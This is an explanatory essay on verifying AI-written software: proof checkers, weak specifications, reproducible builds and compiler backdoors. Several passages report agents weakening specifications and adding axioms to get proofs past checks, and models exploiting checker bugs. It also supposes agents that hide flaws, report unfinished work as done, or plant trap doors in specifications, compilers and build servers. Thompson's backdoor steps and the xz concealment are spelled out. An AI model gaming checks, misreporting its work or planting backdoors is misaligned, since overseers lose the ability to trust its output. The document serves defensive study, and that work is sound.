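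Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof system Isabelle, doubts that the extra checkers have been worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own checker had passed. The August exploits from OpenAI partly weaken his case. Nanoda rejects both, so a company that required proofs to pass nanoda would have been safe from them, although OpenAI revealed the bug, not nanoda.

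### Checkers with proofs of their own

Developers can prove that one checker is correct instead of adding more. The Lean project now has a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept one. This rules out the missing checks that caused most of the 2026 bugs. Con-leche is also fast enough to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

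The theorem leaves three things to trust. The first is set theory, which few people worry about. It has to be trusted because no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so every such proof has to assume something stronger.

The theorem also covers only con-leche's algorithm, not the Lean compiler and runtime that turn it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron, and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's. Lean's strictest mode runs both checkers, along with a version of the official checker that stops when it detects memory corruption.

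An AI wrote con-leche's proof, and the official checker approved it. If that proof exploited a soundness bug, it would guarantee nothing. Other checkers can examine the same proof, so the exploit would have to work on them too, but the argument still relies on the kind of trust that con-leche was meant to replace. Breitner's supervision is some reassurance, because a proof that follows a plan a person understands leaves less room to hide an exploit.

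Other checkers have been verified to different extents. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, checks proofs in a simple logic, and its own correctness proof extends to the machine code, so its compiler is outside the trusted base. MetaRocq describes Rocq's logic within Rocq and includes a checker for a large part of it, verified on the assumption that every computation in the logic eventually ends. Lean4Lean's verification is unfinished and does not yet cover the hardest part to get right, the data types behind the Collatz bug. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

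### Simpler logics

Paulson would rather give the checker less to do. He favours a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, in which the programming language ensures that the rest of the system can create theorems only by calling a small set of functions, one for each rule of logic. Code outside the checker uses these simple rules to build complicated features such as new data types, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem. Lean builds many of these features into the checker, and several of the 2026 bugs were in the code for them.

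Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well. He also regards stored proofs as unnecessary. Leaving them out is a drawback when the proof is malicious, because a second party then has nothing to check on a clean machine and must rely on the system that ran the attacker's code.

Lean's developers are moving partly in his direction. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, and Breitner has built a tool that translates data types into simpler forms and checks the result. The tool catches both of OpenAI's August exploits.

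Lean's logic is a much smaller worry than the checker's code. Logicians already knew that the logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with a seemingly modest assumption, that there are infinitely many of the very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Claims about what a program does can be written as such statements, so if Lean's logic proved a false one, the extended set theory would prove it too.

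### A bet on whether experts will be fooled

In 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false proof will deceive Lean experts within a year. For the deception to count, someone must publish an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it on the community's forum, and at least 48 hours must pass before the flaw becomes known. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement.

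The specialist who expects this to happen works on formal methods and security. He argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, that such training regularly produces models that cheat, and that models are improving quickly. He adds that attackers have broken systems through effects nobody had thought to account for, such as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip changes data in another.

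His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees that more bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit them, but he expects people to notice. The exported proof is inert data, so experts can examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code, and exploits tend to break when someone looks at them in an unusual way. For instance, Lean reports an error when someone writes the malformed declaration from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. The operations an attacker needs are also distinctive enough to find with a text search. The opponent is less sure about an exploit buried in a hundred million lines of generated code, and admits that he has thought less about misleading theorem statements.

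His argument seems sound for a famous conjecture, because experts would rush to examine the proof. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people soon ran con-leche on it. Experts won't rush to examine an urgent patch to a company's key store. If the company installs the patch within hours, it relies on the checkers alone, and a bug that experts would find in a day would be found too late. The company can at least keep every exported proof and run it again whenever a checker gets a fix. If a proof that passed last month fails today, the company would know which code to replace and which agent wrote it.

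## Who decides what has to be proved, and how is that checked?

A company could run an agent's proof through five flawless checkers and still install a backdoor, because the checkers confirm only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may permit the backdoor.

A proof moves trust from the program and its author to the specification and the model of how the hardware and other surroundings behave. Nobody can prove that the specification matches what the system's owners want, because a proof needs formal statements, and what the owners want exists only in their heads and in ordinary language.

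### A specification that permits a disaster

Suppose the owners of the signing service want a routine that signs a release only if two authorised people have approved it. The routine receives the release's hash *h* and a list of approvals. An agent proposes this specification:

```
sign(h, approvals) may return a signature only if
    approvals has at least 2 entries, and
    every entry is a valid approval from someone on the approver list
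```

This looks like the owners' rule. But an attacker who has one old approval, for a harmless release, can put it in the list twice and send it with the hash of a malicious program. The list then has two entries, and both are valid approvals from an authorised person. A routine that signs the malicious program meets the specification. The repair ties the approvals to different people and to this release:

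```
sign(h, approvals) may return s only if
    s is a signature on h, and
    approvals contains valid approvals of h
        from at least 2 different people on the approver list
```

The line about *s* also rules out a routine that takes two honest approvals of one release and returns a signature on a different release, which the original allowed.

Even the repaired version assumes that each key on the approver list belongs to a different person. The routine identifies approvers only by their cryptographic keys, so it counts one person with two listed keys as two people. A better formula can't fix this, so somebody has to control who gets onto the list.

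Experts make similar mistakes. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues examined a verified encryption library from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Its specification was so weak that an "encryption" routine could return a single zero byte for every input and still pass verification. The library's code appeared correct, but the specification would not have stopped a later change from breaking it. They also cite a financial program on a blockchain. Its developers had verified it, but in 2022 its owners found that it let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, meaning that it held whatever the program did.

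### What the xv6 theorem rests on

Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured how much a person must trust to rely on their main theorem about xv6. They had Rocq trace every definition that the theorem's statement uses, directly or indirectly, leaving out the proof. The statement depends on 630 definitions in 4,627 lines, plus the Sail model of the processor.

| What the lines describe | Lines |
|---|---|
| What the console may show | 1,591 |
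| The machine and its shared memory | 1,202 |
| The disk, console and interrupt devices | 1,797 |
| The initial disk, apart from a generated copy of its contents | 37 |
| The processor (Sail model) | 21,212 |

Only 1,591 lines, about 6% of the total, describe what the system should do. Nearly all the rest describe the machine. The total is almost four times as long as the kernel's source code, so by line count, people had more to read with the proof than without it. But line count overstates the extra work, because other projects can also use and test the processor model, and a description of one instruction is easier to judge than kernel code whose correctness depends on what seven other cores are doing.

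The machine model has contained errors. In an early version, every core saw the latest write to memory. Tests on an emulator produced results that this version did not allow, so it had to be replaced. The Sail model also assumes a particular design for the cache that stores address translations, so the theorem may not cover a chip with a different design.

But writing the model down can expose assumptions that testing misses. The xv6 kernel relied on the processor to update certain bits in its page tables. The RISC-V standard requires a kernel to switch this feature on first, but developers had tested xv6 on an emulator that starts with it on. The mistake was found only during an attempt to prove the kernel correct against the standard's model.

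### When agents write the specifications

The agents that weakened specifications in the xv6 project also redefined terms until some guarantees meant little or nothing. The final theorem offers some protection, because its proof fails if it depends on a guarantee that an agent has removed.

Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes added axioms like the one an agent used to get past a bug. For the final theorem, the list contains one standard axiom of logic and two that the processor model needs. Producing the list takes 17 minutes of each full build.

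Neither safeguard caught the flaw in the crash-safety theorem. The theorem was meant to show that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment. But the model restarted the machine each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, not with the disk as the crash had left it. The theorem was true and its proof was valid, but it gave no assurance about the files a real crash leaves behind.

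The project's notes included this flaw in a long list of technical details that the authors had not read in full. They found out near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to archive the documents for finished work and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. The agents had not hidden the flaw, but a scheming agent could have left it out of the notes and reported that the work was done. Then only someone who read the definitions behind the theorem would have found it.

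### Bugs outside the proved part

Even with a good specification, a verified program has to exchange data with unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. The search for bugs took more than eight months.

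| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and its surroundings | 11 | A client could slip extra commands to a server by putting a line break in a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed, so any program passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
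| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because protocols for coordinating servers are notoriously hard to implement. Four widely used or well-known unverified systems had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is loose, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, but it supports the view that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in the connecting layer.

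A missing requirement in IronFleet's specification shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an error. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. IronFleet's code ignored duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. A banking system could then process one withdrawal twice. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked the requirement, but did not consider this a bug. They had known about the omission and thought the application could remove duplicates itself.

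The compression library that Claude wrote and proved in Lean, lean-zip, shows a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. The agent was given the code with the theorems and documentation removed so that it would not know the code was verified. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

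It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no theorems covered. That code used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime's size calculation could overflow, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

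The library's main theorem, that decompressing compressed data recovers the original, is also weaker than it may seem. On its own, it would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. It does not cover files made by anything other than lean-zip's own compressor, which are the files an attacker would send.

### Testing a specification

The table shows what five kinds of check could reveal about the signing routine's faulty specification.

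| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Search for vacuous or missing conditions | The conditions never mention *h*, the hash to sign |
| Deliberate mutation of the code | The proof still passes after someone deletes the test that approvers are different |
| Running the specification on examples | It allows a list that contains the same approval twice |
| Proving consequences | Nobody can prove that every signed release had two approvers |
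| Comparing independent versions | One version allows a request that another forbids |

Goldweber and colleagues built a tool that warns when a specification's conditions on a result do not depend on the input or leave part of the result unrestricted. Its warnings led them to five specification bugs in three of the six real systems they examined. The tool is quick and does not need a finished proof, but it looks only for general patterns, so it would not detect a specification that lets one person give two approvals.

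Conditions on the input need the same scrutiny. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a routine that swaps the case of letters. A verifier accepted the specification even though it allowed the routine to turn "a" into "Q". The specification also required the input to lie within a range that excluded "+", so the proof did not cover that character. If a key store's specification similarly required messages to be well formed, the proof would guarantee nothing about the malformed messages an attacker might send.

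To check a specification by **mutation**, engineers make small deliberate faults in the verified code and run the verifier again. If a faulty version passes, the specification does not forbid that fault. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that made random changes to IronFleet. Depending on the function, it needed 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts on average to find changes that switched off duplicate handling and still passed.

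*MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) automated 40 kinds of change and applied them to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Examining by hand some of the changes that the verifier still accepted revealed five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code. This is evidence that weak specifications are common, though five is a small number. People still have to judge each accepted change, because a good specification deliberately leaves some choices open. Small changes may also miss a weakness that only a larger piece of malicious code could exploit.

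**Executable specifications.** If a specification can run as a program, people can test it on cases whose answers they know. Comparing the xv6 machine model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor revealed 35 differences. This is strong evidence that the method works, but testing gives no assurance about cases that nobody tries.

**Proved consequences.** People can check a specification by proving a consequence of it that they can judge, and the proof covers every case. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value. A person can see that this is wrong without understanding the protocol. Goldweber and colleagues used small proofs of this kind to investigate their suspicions. They found ten specification bugs, all confirmed by the systems' developers,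 with at least one in each of the six real systems. This is the best evidence for any of the five checks, but the check depends on somebody thinking of the consequence.

**Independent versions.** Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had AI models formalise the numerical entry rules for 96 clinical trials. One model wrote a formal rule, the same model or a different one wrote a program, and a verifier checked whether the two versions agreed. When the same model wrote both, they agreed in 59.3% of the cases that Maji could evaluate. With the strongest pair of models, the versions agreed in only 34.4% and contradicted each other about a limit in 42.7%. Some of this disagreement arose because Maji told one model to keep to the exact wording and the other to infer what the doctors meant.

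Disagreement shows people which sentence to clarify, but agreement is weaker evidence. When Maji gave both models a list of facts already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt, because the models no longer had to interpret anything. In another case, a program passed by calling the other model's rule. Even versions that share only the original text can contain the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did.

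### Access policies are specifications too

The policy that a reference monitor enforces is also a specification, and errors in it are hard to find automatically. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that a memory error can make a program crash, but one user reading another's record is an error only if some policy forbids it.

AWS's policy language, Cedar, makes policies easier to check. A Cedar policy consists of rules that permit or forbid an action, depending on who is acting, what they are acting on, and the circumstances. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Because the language is limited, a tool can translate most policies into logical formulas and use a solver to compare them over all possible requests. If a new policy allows a request that the old one did not, the solver can produce an example of such a request.

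Cedar's developers also verified the language itself. They wrote a mathematical model of its rules in Lean, but a separate program, handwritten in Rust, makes the actual decisions. The developers send large numbers of random requests to both and compare the answers. The model serves as an executable specification, but the Rust engine remains in the trusted base, with strong test evidence but no proof. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement code from a narrower language and has a machine check it. The paper acknowledges that "neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it".

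None of this settles whether a formal policy matches the rule people had in mind. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants band members to be able to download her new album. A translator could give each user a role and test `principal.role == "band member"`, but this would let members of any band download it. The correct test is `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`, which checks whether the user belongs to the band that made this album. If the translator's vocabulary contains only roles, later checks cannot detect the mistake because they use the same vocabulary. In the signing service, the same mistake could let someone who approves the company's phone app also approve its firmware.

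AutoCedar tries to narrow the gap by dividing the translation into small pieces. A reviewer approves each term and condition, shown next to the sentence it came from. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts for clarification. It then calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse, and a solver checks the model's policy against those limits.

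In a test on 200 cases, a model that wrote the policy directly got 66% exactly right, while AutoCedar got 89%. Of the 197 policies AutoCedar returned, 178 were right and 19 were wrong despite passing every check, so the limits used to check those 19 must have been mistaken or too loose. Real requirements may be harder, because a model wrote this test's plain-language requirements from formal rules that were already complete.

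*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the model fills in a fixed template and an ordinary compiler builds the policy from it. The system then translates the policy back into words as a check. The template prevents malformed policies, but the translation can hide an error. For example, "Band members may download tracks" fairly describes both the right and the wrong version of the musician's rule.

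*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this translation as an open research problem and explains why agents make it harder. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can choose its permissions once. An agent gets a new task with each request, and its permissions may have to change while it works, so someone or something has to write many more policies, with less time to check each one.

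### May an AI draft the specification?

An AI can draft a specification and stay outside the trusted base only if people check the draft well enough to catch a deliberate weakness. This is harder than catching honest mistakes like those in the studies above, because an agent that writes both the specification and the code can leave a gap where it plans to put a trap door, and can choose a gap that the usual checks miss.

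A model may also do the reviewing, as AutoCedar allows, but if its approval is final, that model is inside the trusted base. Better evidence about the formal statements AI systems work with would help people decide how far to rely on such a reviewer. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs by AI provers and found no unfinished steps. But an automatic comparison suggested that 15.2% of the formal statements in one test set did not match the problems they were supposed to express. This figure is an estimate, though it is close to the rate human experts had found.

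Before relying on a proved program, people have to read:

- the final theorem and every definition it uses, including the conditions it places on inputs
- the list of axioms
- the model of the surroundings, including the state in which each restart begins
- a set of consequences, chosen by someone who did not write the specification and preferably before seeing the draft.

At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need about 46 hours to review xv6's 4,627 lines of definitions, and another 212 hours for the processor model if nobody else had reviewed it. A key store's own specification could be much shorter, but its owners would still need a model of the hardware.

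The owners should then store the approved specification where agents cannot edit it and require two people to approve any change, even when an agent reports that an urgent patch needs a weaker specification.

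## How can builders know that a program matches the source they reviewed?

The signing routine is specified to count approvals of a release's hash. But the approvers read source code, and the hash is computed from the binary. The compiler, the libraries it adds or the build server could insert code during the build, and the service would then sign a program that nobody reviewed. The proofs about seL4 and xv6 rule this out because they cover the binary, but almost no other software has such a proof.

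### A backdoor that no source contains

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a compiler backdoor that nobody can find by reading source code. The attack works because developers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the previous version, so a compiler binary can pass on information that is no longer in its source.

Thompson first gives a harmless example. In the C language, `\v` stands for a character called a vertical tab. To add it to the compiler, a programmer writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, then compiles and installs the new compiler. The programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. This definition is circular, but the installed binary translates `\v` into 11 when it compiles the source, so every later version also contains the number.

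An attacker can hand on a backdoor in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a second password, known to the attacker.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

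From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another backdoored compiler, and every login program it compiles accepts the second password.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea for the attack to an earlier US Air Force study of the Multics operating system. He also reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. In *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi cites online discussions for a different account, in which someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The growth came from a mistake in the backdoor, which defenders can't count on an attacker making.

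An agent that maintains a compiler could plant the kind of backdoor Thompson described, and it would need access to the installed binary only once. The backdoor would remain even if the company then withdrew the agent's access, switched to another model and reviewed every line of source. Freezing the source of a small trusted base would not help either if the company later recompiled that source with the compromised compiler.

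An agent that runs a build server can tamper with a program more easily, without self-copying code, by altering the finished binary or swapping a source file during the build. A second build on a clean machine would expose the change, provided that untampered builds of the same source always produce the same binary.

### Making builds repeatable

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same binary, bit for bit. Most builds are not reproducible by default. According to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), timestamps are by far the most common reason, followed by the path of the build folder. The table gives typical causes and remedies.

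| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A manual page includes the date of the build | Give all tools one fixed date, usually that of the last source change |
| Path | Debugging data includes the name of the build folder | Use the same folder everywhere, or strip the name |
| Order | The disk lists files in a different order on another machine, and a tool packs them in that order | Sort the list first |
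| Machine | The program includes the version of the build machine's kernel | Leave the version out |
| Randomness | A tool gives each part a random identifier | Derive the identifier from the part's contents |

Developers have tools to find these problems. One shuffles the order in which a disk lists its files, to expose builds that depend on that order. Another, diffoscope, unpacks two binaries and shows where they differ. Developers need these tools because a hash comparison shows only whether two binaries differ. A stray date and a backdoor both change the hash, so developers have to remove the harmless differences before they can treat a mismatch as a warning.

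Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, records the exact versions of the tools and libraries behind each official package. An independent rebuilder installs those versions, compiles the source in an isolated environment and compares the result with the package that users download. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, stresses that a rebuilder has to reproduce the official files to find out whether someone has compromised the official build servers, because building a package twice in a laboratory shows only that it can be reproducible.

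Users can enforce the comparison themselves. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) includes a demonstration in which a Debian machine installs a package only after receiving signed confirmations from two rebuilders, and only if all the package's dependencies are also reproducible.

### How much software is reproducible?

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release, code-named forky, if a rebuilder cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older unreproducible packages can stay for now, and the release team grants exceptions on request. Fedora, another distribution, proposed to expect reproducible builds from every package when about 90% of its packages were reproducible, and set a goal of at least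 99%.

Results elsewhere vary widely. The table combines Levsen's figures for Debian with results from papers that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its February, June and July reports.

| Software | Share that rebuilders reproduced bit for bit |
|---|---|
| Debian forky, packages for 64-bit x86 | 97.2% |
| Security updates for Debian's current stable release, 64-bit x86 | 82.7% |
| Nix, a package collection | Up to 93% in 2024 |
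| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker container images from a sample of GitHub projects | 2.7% of those that built at all |

The Debian security figure is the most worrying for a company that installs urgent patches within hours. Only 15 source packages account for the failures, so the figure may not reflect a lasting weakness, but failures in security updates would be especially useful to an attacker.

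A high percentage of reproducible packages can also mislead. On one machine that Levsen describes, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, so the system was 97.35% reproducible. An attacker who controls the official build server needs to tamper with only one of those 60, if it runs with enough privileges.

Dietrich, Sun and colleagues built a tool for Python packages that removes differences its rules classify as harmless before comparing the packages. With this tool, 60.2% of the rebuilds from the same source counted as equivalent for one rebuilding tool and 78.9% for the other. This makes many more packages usable, but it also adds the comparison tool to the trusted base, because a mistake in its rules could make it discard a real backdoor. The tool is also far harder to check than a program that compares bytes.

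A build that was once reproducible may not stay so. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical, or about 78% overall. Most of the failures came from dependencies that had disappeared. A company that wants to be able to investigate an old binary after an incident therefore has to archive the tools and libraries as well as the source.

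### Testing one compiler with another

Rebuilders who follow Debian's records install the same compiler. If that compiler carries Thompson's backdoor, they will all produce the same backdoored binary, and their hashes will match. David Wheeler developed a test for such backdoors, diverse double-compiling, from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) gives the fullest account.

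Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary and *s* its published source. Let *T* be a second compiler with a different origin that can also compile *s*. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* makes from *s*. In the simplest case, the suppliers claim to have compiled *s* with an earlier build of *s* itself. The test then has four steps:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is *A* again. If it isn't, something uncontrolled is affecting the build. A backdoored compiler passes this check, because it copies its backdoor.
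2. Compile *s* with *T* to get *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* with *B* to get *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* will almost never have the same bytes as *A*, because two compilers choose different machine instructions. But both are translations of *s*, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another binary, so *B* and an honest *A* should produce identical output from identical input.

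Suppose the suspect compiler is 1,000,000 bytes without a backdoor and 1,000,400 bytes with one, and *T* is a simple compiler that produces bulky code.

| | If *A* is honest | If *A* has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of *A* | 1,000,000 bytes | 1,000,400 bytes |
| *A* compiles *s* | *A* again | *A* again, backdoor included |
| *T* compiles *s*, giving *B* | 1,800,000 bytes | The same 1,800,000 bytes |
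| *B* compiles *s*, giving *C* | 1,000,000 bytes, identical to *A* | 1,000,000 bytes, different from *A* |

The backdoor never gets a chance to copy itself into *C*, because *A* takes no part in making *C*.

If *C* equals *A*, then *A* does exactly what *s* specifies, with nothing added or removed. Wheeler proved this with an automatic theorem prover and had a separate proof checker confirm the proof. It rests on several assumptions:

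- *T*, the machines that run the test and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would change this particular result. They may be malicious in other ways.
- *T* gives every language feature in *s* the meaning that *s* relies on.
- The compiler that *s* describes is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- The testers have genuine copies of *A* and *s*.

If the files differ, at least one condition has failed, though the cause may be as minor as an unrecorded library version. Matching files don't show that *s* is harmless, so people still have to review it. If a compiler with different source built *A*, the testers compile that parent compiler's source with *T* in step 2, and they have to review both sources.

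Compiling everything with *T* and discarding *A* would make *T* the target for attackers, and *T* may be slow or lack features. To defeat the double test, attackers have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Testers can repeat the test with more compilers, or keep one secret so that attackers don't know what to corrupt.

Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's finding of shared mistakes does not undermine this two-compiler test, because their experiment concerned accidental errors across many inputs. The test uses one input, the compiler source, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. This argument is convincing for accidents, but for deliberate attacks Wheeler assumes that testers have good reason to trust *T*. That assumption is harder to justify if copies of one AI model maintain both compilers. An old compiler from a well-kept archive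 would be a better choice for *T* than a new one, as long as it can still compile *s*, because no current model could have altered it before it was archived.

### Building up from 357 bytes

*T* can also be a compiler that people build up from almost nothing. Every distribution starts from some existing binaries, called its seed. Guix, a distribution whose developers care especially about this problem, used to have a seed of about 250 MB, too much for anyone to realistically inspect. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that Guix's seed was down to 357 bytes.

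The seed is a program called hex0, from a project named stage0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips any comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. The text `B0 01`, for example, becomes the two bytes of an x86 instruction that puts the number 1 in a register. The source of hex0 is also a text file of this kind, with comments explaining the instructions. A patient person can compare its 714 digits with the seed's 357 bytes and look up what every instruction does.

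Each program then builds a slightly more capable one. In the chain that Guix documents, hex0 builds hex1, and a few more steps lead to simple assemblers, which turn named instructions into bytes. These lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C, and then to Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler. From there, developers can build older and then newer versions of the usual GNU tools. More than 22,000 Guix packages now trace back to the seed, though the full chain covers only 32-bit and 64-bit x86 processors.

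In Guix, the chain starts with hex0 running on an ordinary Linux kernel, which could recognise the seed and tamper with its output. live-bootstrap reduces this dependence by starting with a tiny kernel whose source is also in hex0's format. But other software still has to prepare the files first, which the project's documentation in 2024 called an unsolved problem, and nobody has a comparable way to inspect the processor.

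In a master's thesis that the February report describes, Huberdeau presents pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from readable source with any standard Unix command shell. Many teams have written such shells over several decades, so testers can repeat the build with several of them and compare the results.

A small seed also doesn't reduce the amount of source code that people must review, because any compiler in the chain could have a backdoor in its source. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, argue that reproducible builds and bootstrapping can effectively eliminate compromises of the build process, but only when combined with independent, exhaustive and repeated audits of the source.

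### SolarWinds and xz

Two attacks show where the methods help. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds put malware on the server that built Orion, its network management product. When a build began, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and it restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

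Developers who read the source in the company's repository would have found nothing wrong. If the build had been reproducible, a second build on a clean machine could have exposed the attack by producing a different binary before the company signed the first one. Orion's source was not public, so the company or someone it trusted would have had to run the second build.

The attack on xz, a compression library in most Linux systems, came through the source. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. The public repository contained the backdoor's machine code, disguised as test data. A script in the release archive, but not in the repository, unpacked the code during the build and added it to the library. On some systems, the holder of a secret key could then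 run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Rebuilders who started from the official archive would have reproduced the backdoored library perfectly. A reproducible build of malicious source is still malicious.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file is not suspicious in itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues, whose paper appears in the July report, wrote a tool that matches the contents of a release to the version of the repository it came from. They tested it on 2,984 Python packages. Matching by version labels failed for 15% of the packages and left reviewers with over 10.3 million repository changes to examine. Their tool cut this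 to under 65,000. It lists added files separately from altered ones, and the xz script would have been among the added files. But Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository too, where only a careful reader would have had a chance of catching it.

The table compares what each method could expose.

| Method | Tampering on a build server, as at SolarWinds | Malicious release, as with xz | Thompson's compiler backdoor |
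|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuilds | Yes | No | No, if all use the same compiler |
| Comparing archive and repository | No | The extra script, but not the disguised code | No |
| Diverse double-compiling | Only in a compiler's own binary | No | Yes |
| Rebuilding from a tiny seed and comparing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof about the binary | If the change breaks the specification | If the change breaks the specification | If the change breaks the specification |

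An AI that writes code could hide a trap door in reviewed source, much as Jia Tan did, and an AI that administers a build server has the kind of access that the SolarWinds attackers used. A company that uses agents for both jobs needs rebuilds as well as the checks on source described in earlier sections.

### Signed provenance

Many companies use a method that takes less work than rebuilding. Their build service signs a provenance statement, a record of which source, tools and settings produced a binary with a given hash. The in-toto framework supplies a common format for these statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for them. Build Level 1 requires only that the provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key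 away from the commands a build runs.

Provenance lets the signing service refuse a binary that someone compiled on a laptop or from an unapproved copy of the source. At the third level, a malicious build script cannot forge the provenance statement, but an administrator of the build service still can. If SolarWinds had used signed provenance, attackers who controlled its build service could have obtained a validly signed statement naming the clean source. An agent with administrator rights over a build service is therefore inside the trusted base for integrity, whatever level the service meets.

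In a paper summarised in the June report, Bastin and Galowicz describe the security tool DevGuard. They build each release on two separately hosted platforms and compare the hashes. They argue that this protects against tampering better than provenance alone, which seems right because an attacker has to corrupt both platforms in the same way.

Other researchers try to make provenance independent of the service's operator. Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, runs the build in an isolated part of a processor, and the hardware signs the record. This moves trust from the operator to the chip's maker. Ron and Monperrus run the compiler in a way that produces a cryptographic proof that it compiled the claimed source. A customer can check the proof without repeating the build or trusting the machine that ran it. But Thompson's compiler would pass both checks, since it did compile the clean source. Builders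 would still need a compiler binary from somewhere trustworthy, such as a chain that starts with hex0.

### Verified compilers

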